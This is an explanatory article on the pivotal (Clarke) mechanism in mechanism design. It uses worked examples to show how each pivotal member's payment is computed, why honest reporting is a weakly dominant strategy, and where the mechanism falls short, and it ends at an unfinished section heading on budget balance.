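# The pivotal mechanism for yes-or-no committee decisions: why its payments make honesty a dominant strategy, and what they cost

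## What problem does the pivotal mechanism solve?

The pivotal mechanism is a procedure for group decisions on yes-or-no questions. Each member states how much money adopting a proposal, rather than keeping the status quo, is worth to her. The group adds up the statements and adopts the proposal if the total is zero or more. A member whose statement changes the outcome pays an amount equal to the net loss that the change causes the others, and nobody else pays anything. Economists developed the mechanism in the early 1970s to learn what a shared decision is worth to people who can gain by misstating it, a problem many economists had thought insoluble. The pivotal mechanism belongs to mechanism design, the part of game theory that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a result the rule-writer wants.

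### Votes, and numbers without a price

Suppose three households share a private lane, and a committee with one member from each must decide whether to pave it. Paving costs £1,200, which the households would split equally.

| Member | Benefit from paving | Share of cost | Net value of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £1,000 | £400 | £600 |
| Ben | £200 | £400 | −£200 |
| Cleo | £150 | £400 | −£250 |
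| Total | £1,350 | £1,200 | £150 |

The proposal loses a majority vote by two to one, even though Ana would gain £600 and Ben and Cleo would lose £450 between them. If the lane were paved, Ana could pay Ben £200 and Cleo £250, leaving neither worse off than before, and still be £150 better off herself. A majority vote can reject such a proposal because ballots record only whether each member is for or against it, not how much they would gain or lose.

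Majority voting does not always go wrong like this. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, cite Howard Bowen's 1943 result that majority rule is efficient when the strength of voters' preferences follows a symmetric distribution. A majority vote follows the median member, whereas the total depends on the average, and in a symmetric distribution the median and the average are equal. On the lane committee, the median member loses £200 while the average member gains £50. The danger is greatest when a few people have a lot at stake and many others have a little at stake on the opposite side.

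Asking members for their numbers and adding them up solves the problem only if they answer truthfully. If all three do, the total is £150 and the lane is paved. But Ben can save himself £200 by claiming that paving would cost him £400 rather than £200, because the total then falls to −£50 and the proposal fails. Ana, anticipating this, has just as good a reason to claim a gain of £2,000. A supporter never loses by reporting a higher figure and sometimes gains, and the same is true of an opponent reporting a lower one, so members report the most extreme figures the rules allow. If the limit is £10,000 in either direction, Ana reports £10,000, Ben and Cleo report −£10,000 each, and the proposal fails. When everyone reports the limit, adding up the figures gives the same result as the simple vote it was meant to improve on.

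Suppose the committee drops the equal shares, asks each household for its benefit from paving, goes ahead if the answers cover the £1,200, and divides the cost in proportion to them. Now the temptation is to understate. If Ana and Cleo answer truthfully, Ben can put his benefit at £50 instead of £200. The answers still add up to £1,200, so the lane gets paved, and he pays £50 instead of the roughly £178 he would have paid for an honest answer. Ana can make the same calculation and answer £850. If both of them do it, the answers come to only £1,050 and the lane doesn't get paved. This is the free-rider problem, which was the one the economist Edward Clarke worked on. In *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971), he analysed taxes set in proportion to the demand people reveal, and found that people understate their demand even when each takes the others' behaviour as given. Someone who tries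 to influence the others as well can understate further and shift more of the cost onto them.

Compensating the losers fails too, as Tideman and Tullock point out, because it rewards inflated losses. If the committee goes back to equal shares and promises to cover whatever loss a member reports, Cleo can report a loss of £400, which leaves the total at exactly zero. The proposal passes and she collects £400 for a loss of £250.

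In 1954, Paul Samuelson had extended this pessimism to any scheme a government might use to question people about public goods, arguing that "any one person can hope to snatch some selfish benefit" by departing from it. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) reports that this led many economists to think there was no point in looking for a solution. In all the schemes above, a member's report moves money or the decision in her favour without making her bear the cost to the others. The pivotal mechanism's charge is designed to make her bear that cost.

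### The model

A committee of *n* members, numbered 1 to *n*, must either adopt a proposal or keep the status quo. Member *i*'s **valuation**, *v*ᵢ, is how much money adopting the proposal is worth to her compared with keeping the status quo. It is positive if she supports the proposal and negative if she opposes it. Valuations are private, meaning each member knows her own and nobody else can check it. Her **report**, *r*ᵢ, is the figure she gives the committee, which may or may not equal *v*ᵢ.

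The **efficient decision** is to adopt the proposal exactly when

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ≥ 0.

The committee cannot apply this test directly, since it sees only reports. It adopts the proposal when *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≥ 0, and this is sure to be the efficient decision if everyone reports honestly. (Conventions for an exact tie differ. Tideman and Tullock toss a coin. Here a total of zero means adoption.)

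Members may also have to pay. Write *p*ᵢ for member *i*'s payment, with a negative number meaning that she receives money. Her wellbeing is then *v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ if the committee adopts the proposal and −*p*ᵢ if it does not. Economists call this **quasi-linear utility**. The payment is simply subtracted, and a pound is worth the same to a member however many she has and whichever way the decision goes. Clarke made the assumption in a slightly different form, that a person's demand for the public good does not change with her income. Quasi-linearity is a strong assumption, but it allows a single number to sum up how much a member cares, and it remains standard. *Binary public decisions with a status quo* (Athanasiou and Valletta, 2023), for instance, starts from the same two alternatives and quasi-linear preferences.

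The model doesn't need a separate term for the project's cost. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, set the cost at zero and handle costly projects by subtracting an equal share of the cost from each person's valuation, as the last column of the table does for the lane. They also mention that one can leave the benefits gross and add the government as an artificial player whose valuation is minus the cost. For the lane, this gives the same total, £1,350 − £1,200 = £150.

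The shares need not be equal. In Clarke's scheme they can be arbitrary, and he imagines that a court might assign them, but they must add up to the cost and be fixed before anyone reports. If they were fixed afterwards, a member could lower her share by lowering her report, and the free-rider problem would return. How the committee divides the cost doesn't affect which decision is efficient, because the shares always subtract the same total, but it can change the result of a vote. If the committee charges Ana £900, Ben £170 and Cleo £130, their valuations become £100, £30 and £20, and paving the lane passes unanimously. To find shares like these, however, the committee would already have to know the benefits it is trying to discover.

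### What a dominant strategy asks of a member

A report is a **dominant strategy** for a member if it leaves her at least as well off as any other report would, whatever the others report. Often, other reports would have done equally well. A dominant strategy can be dishonest. In the version of the lane decision with free reports and a £10,000 limit, every member's dominant strategy is to exaggerate as far as the limit allows. A mechanism is **strategy-proof** when the *honest* report is a dominant strategy for every member.

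Under the rule that divided the cost in proportion to reported benefits, Ben cannot choose well without guessing what Ana will do, and she is meanwhile guessing about him. If Ana and Cleo tell the truth, his best answer is £50. If Ana instead says £900, he has to say £150 to get the lane paved. If she says £800, he would have to say £250, which is more than paving is worth to him. Game theorists usually analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each person's choice is best given the choices of the rest. An equilibrium shows where play might settle, but it gives Ben little help unless he has good reason to expect the others to play their parts in it.

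William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) drew this contrast for auctions. In the usual sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose there are *N* bidders, and each one's value for the object is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of her value, which is half against one rival and four-fifths against four. To work this out, a bidder needs to know how many rivals she has and how their values are distributed, and she has to trust them to do the same calculation. When the bidders' values are distributed differently, the mathematics soon becomes intractable, and the object can go to someone who values it less than a rival does. Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder win but pay the second-highest bid. Each bidder then does best to bid exactly what the object is worth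 to her, so she doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the market.

Tideman and Tullock claim the same advantage for committees. They write that their process does not require voters to hold any special beliefs, unlike three earlier voting schemes, including one by Tideman. Whoever designs the rules also benefits, because they can predict what members will report without knowing what members believe about one another.

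### From auctions to committees

Vickrey's paper is remembered for the second-price auction, but its first section is closer to the committee's problem. He did not discuss public goods there or elsewhere in the paper, but he imagined a public agency through which all sales of some commodity must pass. Buyers and sellers report their whole demand and supply schedules, and the agency sets the terms of trade so that nobody can profit by misreporting. However, the agency would have to pay sellers more than it took from buyers, and Vickrey thought it "highly doubtful" that carrying out the scheme in full could ever be justified.

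Ten years later, Clarke asked how much of a public good a community should buy, given that everyone will share it. Each person has a pre-assigned share of the cost and reports a demand schedule. Anyone whose report changes the quantity also pays for the loss that each unit of the change causes everyone else. Total contributions always cover the cost of supply and can exceed it, whereas Vickrey's scheme ran a deficit. The paper is hard to follow. Tideman (2013) reports in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process* that Gordon Tullock accepted it for the journal *Public Choice* without understanding it, because it would be important if it was right.

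Theodore Groves had meanwhile studied the problem within a firm. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973), an early version of which he presented at a congress in 1970, considers a conglomerate whose head allocates resources based on what the division managers tell him. A manager may do better for his own division by lying. Groves proposes paying each manager his own division's profit plus the profit the head expects the other divisions to earn, minus a fixed sum. A manager who misleads the head then bears the losses this causes other divisions. Groves proved that honest messages form a Nash equilibrium, a weaker property than dominance.

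In *Incentives and public inputs*, Groves and Loeb (1975) extended the approach to goods that several parties share. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, describe the model as a group of firms using an input supplied by a central agency, which knows only the revenue functions the firms choose to reveal. Groves and Loeb arrived at Clarke's mechanism without knowing of his work. In 1976 Tideman and Tullock set out the version for two options, which Clarke had treated only "cryptically" in a second paper, and brought the idea to a wider audience. Clarke's papers had made very little impact on economists until then, which Tideman and Tullock attributed partly to his prose and partly to an idea that contradicted the intuition of almost any welfare economist.

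Clarke's own supervisor, George Stigler, was among the unpersuaded. Clarke had written the idea up as a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, but Stigler did not believe that he had solved the problem and refused him the degree. Clarke left without it and made his career in government. Chicago awarded him the doctorate in 1978. This account comes from a former colleague's tribute, which the Cato Institute published after Clarke's death in 2013. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Edward H. Clarke ’62* gives the same essentials: the faculty refused the degree because they thought the problem unsolvable, and Clarke received it about ten years later. The Princeton notice lists Samuelson among the doubting faculty but also places him at MIT, so it was more likely his 1954 argument that influenced the Chicago economists. According to the tribute, Stigler gave way after colleagues warned him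 how it would look if Clarke won a Nobel Prize for a rejected thesis, which may be true but is one friend's account.

### The names

Because the mechanism had so many discoverers, several related names are in use. "Clarke tax" is Tideman and Tullock's term for the payment alone, and "demand-revealing process" is their term for the whole procedure. "Groves mechanism" refers to a family of mechanisms that includes the pivotal mechanism. Every mechanism in the family chooses the decision that is efficient according to the reports, and pays each committee member the total value the others report for that decision, minus an amount that does not depend on her own report. The mechanisms differ only in the amount subtracted.

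"VCG" stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Dekel, Geanakoplos and Kominers credit Green and Laffont with the name in *Jerry R. Green (1946-)*, but Green and Laffont's 1977 paper on public projects uses "the Groves mechanism". Some writers use VCG to mean the whole Groves family, and others use it to mean Clarke's payment rule applied to any number of options, including in auctions.

"Pivotal mechanism" is the narrowest and most descriptive of these names, since the only members who pay are the pivotal ones, whose reports change the outcome. It is a keyword in a catalogue entry for Laffont and Green (1978), in *Satisfactory mechanisms for environments*. "Clarke mechanism" means the same thing.

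## How is each member's payment calculated?

The committee can work out every payment from the reports alone:

1. Each member submits a report without seeing the others'.
2. The committee adds up the reports and adopts the proposal if the total is zero or more.
3. It then takes the members one at a time and adds up the reports again with that member's left out.
4. It checks whether this smaller sum would have led to the same decision.
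5. If so, the member pays nothing. If not, she is pivotal, and she pays the absolute value of the smaller sum (the sum with any minus sign dropped).

On the lane committee, honest reports of £600, −£200 and −£250 add up to £150, so the committee paves the lane. Without Ana's report the sum would be −£450 and the lane would stay as it is, so Ana is pivotal and pays £450. The sum would be £350 without Ben's report and £400 without Cleo's, so neither of them changes the decision and neither pays. Ana pays the £450 on top of her £400 share of the paving, and she still ends up £150 better off than with no paving. Ben and Cleo do not receive her money, because compensating them would again reward members for inflating their losses.

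When we leave out Ana's report, we keep the cost shares fixed and work out what Ben and Cleo would choose with Ana still paying her £400. If she had moved away instead, they would have to pay £600 each. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) makes this explicit by comparing the other members' benefits with their shares of the cost. For Ben and Cleo, that is £350 against £800, which again gives −£450.

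### The formula

Write *S*ᵢ for the sum of all the reports except member *i*'s, and let *x* be 1 if the committee adopts the proposal and 0 if it keeps the status quo. Member *i* pays

*p*ᵢ = max(*S*ᵢ, 0) − *S*ᵢ*x*,

where max(*S*ᵢ, 0) means *S*ᵢ or zero, whichever is larger. There are four cases:

| | Proposal adopted (*x* = 1) | Status quo kept (*x* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Others favour it on balance (*S*ᵢ ≥ 0) | *S*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ = 0 | *S*ᵢ − 0 = *S*ᵢ |
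| Others oppose it on balance (*S*ᵢ < 0) | 0 − *S*ᵢ = −*S*ᵢ | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The first term, max(*S*ᵢ, 0), is the value the others would have received if they had decided without her. The second, *S*ᵢ*x*, is the value they get from the actual decision. Her payment is the difference, which is the net loss her influence causes them, called her **externality**. It can't be negative, because the first term is the most the others could get from either decision.

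With more than two options, the first term becomes the highest total the others could get from any one option. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) states the rule in this general form. Like many papers, it writes the payment as a transfer to the member, so its figures are zero or negative.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, call this quantity a "revealed externality", meaning the cost to other people implied by what they say and do. If those people exaggerate, a pivotal member pays for losses that nobody suffers.

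### Two worked examples

Tideman and Tullock illustrate the rule with three voters choosing between two options. If we treat one option as the proposal and the other as the status quo, the voters value the proposal at +$30, −$60 and +$40. Everyone reports honestly, so the total is +$10 and the proposal passes.

| Voter | Report | Sum of the other reports | Decision without her | Payment | Valuation less payment |
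|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$30 | −$20 | Status quo | $20 | $10 |
| 2 | −$60 | +$70 | Adopt | $0 | −$60 |
| 3 | +$40 | −$30 | Status quo | $30 | $10 |

Voter 1 pays $20 because adopting the proposal costs voter 2 $60 and benefits voter 3 by $40. Voter 3 pays $30 because adopting it costs voter 2 $60 and benefits voter 1 by $30. Each payment is calculated separately, by comparing the actual decision with the one that would have been made without that voter, so voter 2's loss counts in full in both payments rather than being split between them. If voter 2 had overstated her loss as $65, the proposal would still have passed, but voters 1 and 3 would have paid $25 and $35.

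The pivotal mechanism can overrule a majority. Suppose five people share a garden, and one of them values permission to keep bees there at £90. The other four object, with valuations of −£10, −£10, −£5 and −£5. She would lose a vote four to one, but under the mechanism the valuations sum to +£60, so she gets her bees. Without her report the sum is −£30, so she pays £30, which equals the total cost of the bees to her neighbours. Leaving out a £10 objector gives a sum of £70, and leaving out a £5 objector gives £65. Both sums are still positive, so none of the objectors is pivotal and none of them pays.

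### Several pivotal members, or none

Comparing reports with the total is a quicker way to find the pivotal members. When the proposal passes, a supporter is pivotal if her report is larger than the total, and she pays the difference. The beekeeper's £90 exceeds the £60 total, so the payment is £30. In the three-voter example, both supporters are pivotal because each one's report exceeds the $10 total. When the status quo wins, the same comparison applies to the opponents, with the minus signs dropped. A member on the losing side is never pivotal, since leaving out her report only widens the margin against her.

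The narrower the margin, the more members are likely to pay. If the margin is smaller than every report on the winning side, every member on that side is pivotal. If it is at least as large as the biggest report on that side, nobody is. For example, reports of +£50, +£40 and −£20 give a margin of £70, so the committee would still adopt the proposal if any one report were removed. If a committee has two or more members and they all support the proposal, none of them is pivotal.

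Members may also have to pay when the committee rejects a proposal. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives the example of a project that costs 30, split equally among three people who value it at 4, 3 and 22. After subtracting their shares of 10, their valuations are −6, −7 and +12. The total is −1, so the project does not go ahead. Without the first person, the total would have been +5, and without the second, +6, either of which would have approved the project. The first person therefore pays 5 and the second pays 6.

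In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell proposes as a minimal criterion that no one should pay if nothing is produced, and shows that the Clarke mechanism violates it. But if the payment is a charge for an externality, it makes sense for members who block a project to pay, because they deprive its supporters of something they wanted. *A Primer on Strategic Games* also calls the payments a deficiency, but adds that every strategy-proof mechanism for this kind of project has the same deficiency if it makes the efficient decision and never needs outside money. Fryxell's own mechanism balances its budget only approximately, though the imbalance vanishes as the population grows.

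### A price the member cannot move

Member *i*'s report is not part of *S*ᵢ, so it can affect her payment only by changing the decision. As Tideman and Tullock describe it, she can leave the outcome as it would be without her and pay nothing, or change it and pay the net loss the others report. In their example, voter 1's price for changing the outcome is $20. If she reports less than $20, the proposal fails and she pays nothing. If she reports $20 or more, it passes and she pays $20, however much she reports. Voter 2 could have blocked the proposal by reporting a loss of more than $70, but she would then have paid $70 to avoid a loss of $60. An honest report is a dominant strategy because no member can change her own price.

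Tideman and Plassmann point out that a pivotal member never pays more than the size of her own report, because her report has to be at least as large as the sum it overturns. If she reports honestly, she never pays more than her preferred outcome is worth to her.

A member's report can change what others pay even when it doesn't change her own payment. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2018), in *Sequential mechanism design*, consider members who report one after another, each hearing the earlier reports. A project costs 300, split equally, and players A, B and C value it at 60, 70 and 250. With honest reports the project goes ahead and C pays 70. Suppose A reports last. B and C have already reported enough to cover the cost, so no report from A can stop the project. If A reports 300 instead of 60, A's own payment is still zero and A is no better or worse off, but C is no longer pivotal and no longer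 pays the 70.

A member who wants to be certain of paying nothing can report zero, which has the same effect as abstaining because the total is then the sum of the others' reports. Tideman and Tullock therefore describe a voter's rights under the rule as an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". But avoiding being pivotal just to avoid the payment can leave a member worse off. *Game Theory* gives the example of a member who would gain 20 from a project, after paying her share of the cost, when the other reports sum to −15. If she reports zero, the project fails and she gets nothing. If she reports 20, it goes ahead, she pays 15, and she is 5 better off.

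### Ties

The rule in *Game Theory* rejects the project when the total is exactly zero. Tideman and Tullock toss a coin instead and count every voter on the winning side as having changed the outcome. The formula needs no special rule for ties, because it gives the right payments once *x* is settled.

If members are honest, it makes no difference to any of them how the committee breaks the tie. Suppose the bees were worth only £30 to the beekeeper, so that the five reports sum to zero. If the committee allows the bees, she pays £30 for something worth £30 to her, and her neighbours lose £10, £10, £5 and £5. If it refuses, she gets nothing and pays nothing, while each neighbour pays the amount they would have lost if the bees were allowed.

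The reports can also tie without member *i*'s. In that case *S*ᵢ is zero, and she pays nothing, whatever the committee decides.

### The second-price auction

The same rule produces Vickrey's second-price auction. *A Primer on Strategic Games* applies it to three bidders, A, B and C, who value an object at 18, 21 and 24. With honest bids, C wins. If C had stayed away, B would have won, giving A and B a combined value of 21. With C there, they get nothing, so C's externality is 21, the second-highest bid. A and B have externalities of zero because C would still have won if either had stayed away. C pays 21 whatever she bids, as long as she wins.

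With two bidders, the auction and the Clarke mechanism are identical, as Tideman and Plassmann note. If B and C form a committee of two to decide whether the object should go to C rather than B, C values the proposal at +24 and B values it at −21. The total is +3, so the proposal passes and C pays 21. The two methods also treat ties the same way. When two bidders tie for first place, the winner pays her own bid and gains nothing from winning.

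However, an auction for one object has only one winner, so at most one bidder pays. A committee's decision applies to everyone, so several supporters can each be necessary to the result, and each pays separately. An auction also has a seller to receive the money, whereas a committee must send the payments outside the group.

### Compared with the deciding vote

Tideman and Tullock see "a certain family resemblance" between their rule and majority voting. In both, a member usually has to accept what the others want but can sometimes change it. Under majority rule she can do so only if the others are evenly split, while under the pivotal mechanism she can do so whenever her report outweighs their combined net opposition. In the four-to-one vote on the bees, nobody casts a deciding vote, because the beekeeper would lose whichever member stayed home. Under the mechanism, the beekeeper is pivotal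 because her report outweighs the combined opposition of the other four.

In a three-to-two majority vote, each of the three winners is decisive and pays nothing, even if the two losers lose far more than the winners gain. The pivotal mechanism charges members for the net loss their influence causes the others, which is sometimes zero. If a committee has an odd number of members, all with the same amount at stake, for or against, the mechanism makes the same decision as a majority vote. A member can then be pivotal only when the others' reports cancel out exactly, so nobody pays.

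## Why is an honest report a dominant strategy?

A member cannot change her own price for reversing the committee's decision, so she can only choose whether to pay it. If she reports honestly, she pays for the reversal exactly when it is worth the price to her. Checking each case proves this and shows what she risks with each kind of lie. A shorter argument, which goes back to Groves, shows that the payment gives every member the same stake in the decision.

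### Buying a reversal

Take one member with valuation *v*, and let *S* be the sum of the other reports. Members report without seeing one another's figures, so *S* stays the same whatever she reports. If *S* is negative, the committee keeps the status quo unless her report outweighs the opposition, and reversing the decision costs her |*S*|, the size of *S* without its minus sign. If *S* is zero or more, the committee adopts the proposal unless she reports a large enough loss, and blocking it costs her *S*. Her wellbeing is therefore one of four amounts:

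| | Proposal adopted | Status quo kept |
|---|---|---|
| Others oppose it on balance (*S* < 0) | *v* − \|*S*\| | 0 |
| Others favour it on balance (*S* ≥ 0) | *v* | −*S* |

Subtracting the payment from the valuation, pound for pound, assumes quasi-linear utility. The table also assumes that she cares only about the decision and her own payment. *Game Theory* notes that honest bidding stops being dominant in a second-price auction if a losing bidder cares how much the winner pays, whether out of spite or generosity. Honest reporting likewise stops being dominant for a committee member who cares what the others pay.

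Suppose she supports the proposal. If the others favour it too, she gets it free. If they oppose it, she must pay |*S*| to have it adopted, which she should do when *v* is at least |*S*|. With an honest report the total is *v* − |*S*|, which is zero or more in exactly those cases. Overstating her valuation makes a difference only when |*S*| is above *v* but no higher than her report, and then she pays more than the proposal is worth to her. Understating it makes a difference only when |*S*| is above her report but no higher than *v*, and then the proposal fails when paying for it would have left her better off or, if |*S*| equals *v*, no worse off.

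An opponent can buy the status quo, which is worth the loss she would avoid. If the others also oppose the proposal, she pays nothing. If they favour it, an honest report blocks it exactly when her loss is greater than *S*. If she exaggerates her loss, she may pay more to block the proposal than she would have lost had it passed. If she understates her loss, the proposal may pass when she could have blocked it for less than she loses. A member with nothing at stake reports zero and never buys anything.

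In the three-voter example from Tideman and Tullock, voter 3 values the proposal at $40 and faces a price of $30, so an honest report leaves her $10 better off. If she reported $25, the proposal would fail and she would lose that gain. If she reported $100, nothing would change. But she doesn't know the price when she reports. If voter 2 had reported a loss of $75 instead of $60, the price would have been $45, and by reporting $100 voter 3 would have paid $45 for a proposal worth $40 to her. With an honest report of $40, the proposal would have failed.

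Voter 2, the opponent, would have to pay $70 to block the proposal, so she does better to accept her loss of $60. If the two supporters had reported only $50 between them, an honest report would have blocked the proposal and she would have paid $50. If she had instead claimed a loss of $45, the proposal would have passed and she would have lost $60.

### Groves's argument

In both rows of the table of wellbeing, the first amount exceeds the second by *v* + *S*. So whichever way the others lean, adopting the proposal is worth *v* + *S* more to her than rejecting it, once we count the payment. Without the payment, the difference would be *v*. The payment adds the others' reported valuations to her own.

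The formula for the payment gives the same result. With *x* equal to 1 if the committee adopts the proposal and 0 if it doesn't, her wellbeing is

*vx* − [max(*S*, 0) − *Sx*] = (*v* + *S*)*x* − max(*S*, 0).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Her report appears in neither *S* nor max(*S*, 0), and the others cannot adjust their reports to hers. She can therefore affect her wellbeing only through *x*.
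2. She does best if *x* is 1 when *v* + *S* is positive and 0 when it is negative. If it is exactly zero, she doesn't mind. Adding *v* and *S* like this again relies on quasi-linear utility, since one is her own benefit and the other reaches her as money.
3. The committee sets *x* to 1 exactly when her report plus *S* is zero or more. If she reports *v*, it applies the very test that she would apply herself.

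The last step works only if the committee follows its rule. Green and Laffont's model assumes that everyone knows the procedure and that the government must act on the announced preferences.

Applied to the three voters, the argument gives these figures:

| Voter | Own valuation plus others' reports | Amount she cannot affect | Wellbeing if adopted | Wellbeing if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 − $20 = $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
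| 2 | −$60 + $70 = $10 | $70 | −$60 | −$70 |
| 3 | $40 − $30 = $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |

All three now have $10 to gain from adoption. Voter 2 still dislikes the proposal, but she would rather let it pass than pay $70 to stop it.

An honest report is the member's best choice even if the other members lie, because *S* is the sum of what they report, whether or not their reports are true. Their lies may still lead the committee to the wrong decision. If they are honest, *v* + *S* is the true total, so she wants the efficient decision.

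Groves reached this idea by comparing ways of paying managers. Giving each manager a share of the firm's total profit also makes him want what is best for the firm, but the head of the firm has to know the total. A committee can't observe what a paved lane is worth to Ana, but it doesn't need to, because she enjoys that benefit directly. Her payment only has to account for the lane's value to everyone else. Similarly, the managers in Groves's model keep their own divisions' profits, and the head can work out the payments without knowing how accurate the managers' messages are.

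In Groves's model, managers sent only partial information and also made decisions of their own, and he proved only that honesty was a Nash equilibrium. Holmstrom (1979) credits Groves and Loeb with showing that the same scheme makes honesty a dominant strategy when people can communicate their preferences in full. In a yes-or-no decision, they can do so with a single number.

Both proofs also assume that a member's report affects her only through the decision and her own payment. If she received a share of the money the others pay, she would have a reason to raise their payments. Tideman and Tullock add that whoever sets the members' cost shares must not base them on the members' past reports. Otherwise Ana might understate the value of paving the lane this year to get a smaller share of next year's drainage bill.

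### Why the dominance is only weak

A weakly dominant strategy can tie with other strategies, and an honest report usually does here. The next table shows how voter 1, who values the proposal at $30, would fare with three reports.

| Sum of the other reports | Reports $10 | Reports $30 (honest) | Reports $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| −$40 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| −$20 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
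| −$5 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| +$10 | $30 | $30 | $30 |

Each lie ties with honesty in four of the five rows and does worse in the fifth. Apt and Estévez-Fernández prove that in every Groves mechanism, a false report that leads to the same decision leaves the member as well off as an honest one, and a false report that leads to a decision with a lower total value leaves her worse off. They note that the ties are of limited use to her, since she would have to know the other reports to be sure of one.

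Green and Laffont, in *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, work out what a lie costs a member when it changes the decision. The cost is the difference between the member's valuation and the price, |*v* + *S*|, which is never more than the size of the lie. Voter 1 can lose at most $15 by reporting $45, and she loses the full $15 only if the other reports sum to −$45. A small lie is unlikely to change the decision, and it costs little if it does.

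If the others' reports can sum to any amount, every false report does worse than the truth against some of those sums, so honesty is the only dominant strategy. However, if all valuations and reports are in whole dollars, a member can also understate by one dollar at no risk. Understating by a dollar changes the decision only when the honest total is exactly zero, and in that case she is equally well off either way.

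### Honest reports and Nash equilibrium

If everyone reports honestly, nobody can gain by changing her report alone, so honest reporting is also a Nash equilibrium. Green and Laffont argue that this equilibrium has "a strong claim on our attention" because honesty is dominant for each person. An equilibrium strategy need only be best when the others play their equilibrium strategies, but an honest committee member could not have done better with a different report, whatever the others reported.

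The pivotal mechanism also has other Nash equilibria, and in some of them the committee takes the wrong decision. Suppose voters 1 and 3 each report $10 instead of $30 and $40, while voter 2 honestly reports a loss of $60. The total is −$40 and the proposal fails, although it would have been worth $10 to the three of them together. To get it passed, voter 1 would have to pay $50 for something worth $30 to her, and voter 3 would have to pay $50 for something worth $40. Voter 2 pays $20 to avoid a loss of $60, so she can't gain by changing her report alone, and neither can the others.

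Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) prove in *Secure implementation* that no choice of payments can remove this problem. They call a rule securely implementable if some mechanism gives everyone a dominant strategy that leads to the right outcome and has no Nash equilibrium that leads to a wrong one. They show that when valuations can be any number, no rule that always makes the efficient yes-or-no decision is securely implementable, even if the payments don't have to balance. The proof starts from a proposal that should pass and lowers two members' reports until neither member alone can get it passed at a price worth paying.

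The difficulty arises because there are only two options, so many different reports lead to the same decision. If the committee were choosing how much of a divisible public good to buy, even a small misreport could change the quantity, and Saijo and colleagues find standard cases of this kind in which every Groves mechanism is secure. A yes-or-no rule can also be secure if it gives up efficiency. For example, a rule could let any member veto the proposal, but then Ben or Cleo could stop the paving of the lane.

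How much the bad equilibria matter depends on how members come to choose their reports. Neither supporter has a reason to move to a report of $10. If voter 1 thinks there is any chance that voter 3 will be honest, she does better to be honest herself, because if voter 3 is honest, reporting $10 would lose her a gain of $10. But if both are in the habit of reporting $10, neither loses anything by her own lie, so neither will learn from experience to stop. Dominance gives members a good reason to be honest but doesn't guarantee that they will be, so experiments are needed to find out whether people do report honestly.

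### Honesty out of self-interest

A member pays the tax only if their report changes the decision. Nobody checks whether the report is true, so an honest member may pay a good deal and a liar may pay nothing. Tideman and Tullock say that the tax "penalizes concealment or falsification", which wrongly makes it sound like a fine for lying.

Even a selfish member who is willing to lie has no better report than the honest one. The proofs therefore don't assume that members want to tell the truth or feel a duty to. A member who thinks lying is wrong would also report honestly under the simple adding-up rule, but there she would let less scrupulous members exaggerate to her disadvantage.

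An honest report also states only what the proposal is worth to the member herself, leaving out her concern for others. Suppose Ana feels bad about her neighbours' losses from paving the lane and reports a gain of £400 instead of £600. The total falls from £150 to −£50, and the committee rejects a proposal that it should have adopted. Ben's and Cleo's losses were already in the total, and Ana has counted part of them a second time. The committee uses the payment to make each member take account of everyone else.

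### Taking part and becoming informed

The dominance argument compares the reports a member could make and assumes that reporting takes no time or effort. An honest report is then at least as good as staying at home, which has the same effect as reporting zero. But attending a meeting and working out what a proposal is worth both take time. Tideman and Tullock admit that their process shares this "serious problem" with all other voting systems. The only self-interested reason to vote is the chance of changing the outcome, and in a large group that chance is usually so small that people might reasonably decide not to vote.

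Green and Laffont measure the incentive by what a member can expect to gain from telling the truth rather than giving some other fixed answer, and they show that it shrinks to nothing as the group grows. To illustrate this, they assume that the sum of the other reports follows a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution centred on zero, with a variance that grows in proportion to the number of people. Suppose a member values a proposal at £100, and each of the others has a valuation drawn from a distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £100. Their formula then gives the following figures for reporting £100 rather than zero:

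| Other members | Chance that her report changes the decision | Expected gain after payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | £6.26 |
| 100 | 4% | £1.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | £0.20 |

With ten others, the expected gain might be worth a few minutes of her time. With ten thousand, it would be less than the price of a stamp. These estimates are high because they assume that the others are evenly divided on average. If the others lean clearly one way, her chance of changing the decision falls much faster as the group grows.

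A member who takes part may still not know her own valuation. In Green and Laffont's model, each person can pay a cost to discover it, and the cost differs from person to person. Those who don't pay do best to report their expected valuation, which is zero in the model. A person pays only if her cost is below a cut-off, which falls towards zero as the group grows. The cut-off is higher when people are more uncertain about their valuations, since they then have more to learn. Tideman and Tullock likewise expect "ill-informed voting", as under majority rule. They think their process gives people a somewhat stronger motive to decide sensibly, but people must also report more than a yes or a no, so they leave open which system ill-informed voting affects more.

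Green and Laffont's remedy is to ask only a random sample of the population. Each person in the sample then has a better chance of changing the decision, and so more reason to find out what the project is worth to her. But sampling error can lead to a mistaken decision, which affects everyone, including people outside the sample. The results can also be biased if people who find it easy to work out their valuations tend to value the project differently from the rest. Paying everyone in the sample to become informed would not solve this, because the organisers cannot tell whether people who take the money have thought about the question.

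## Could another payment rule do the same job and balance the budget?

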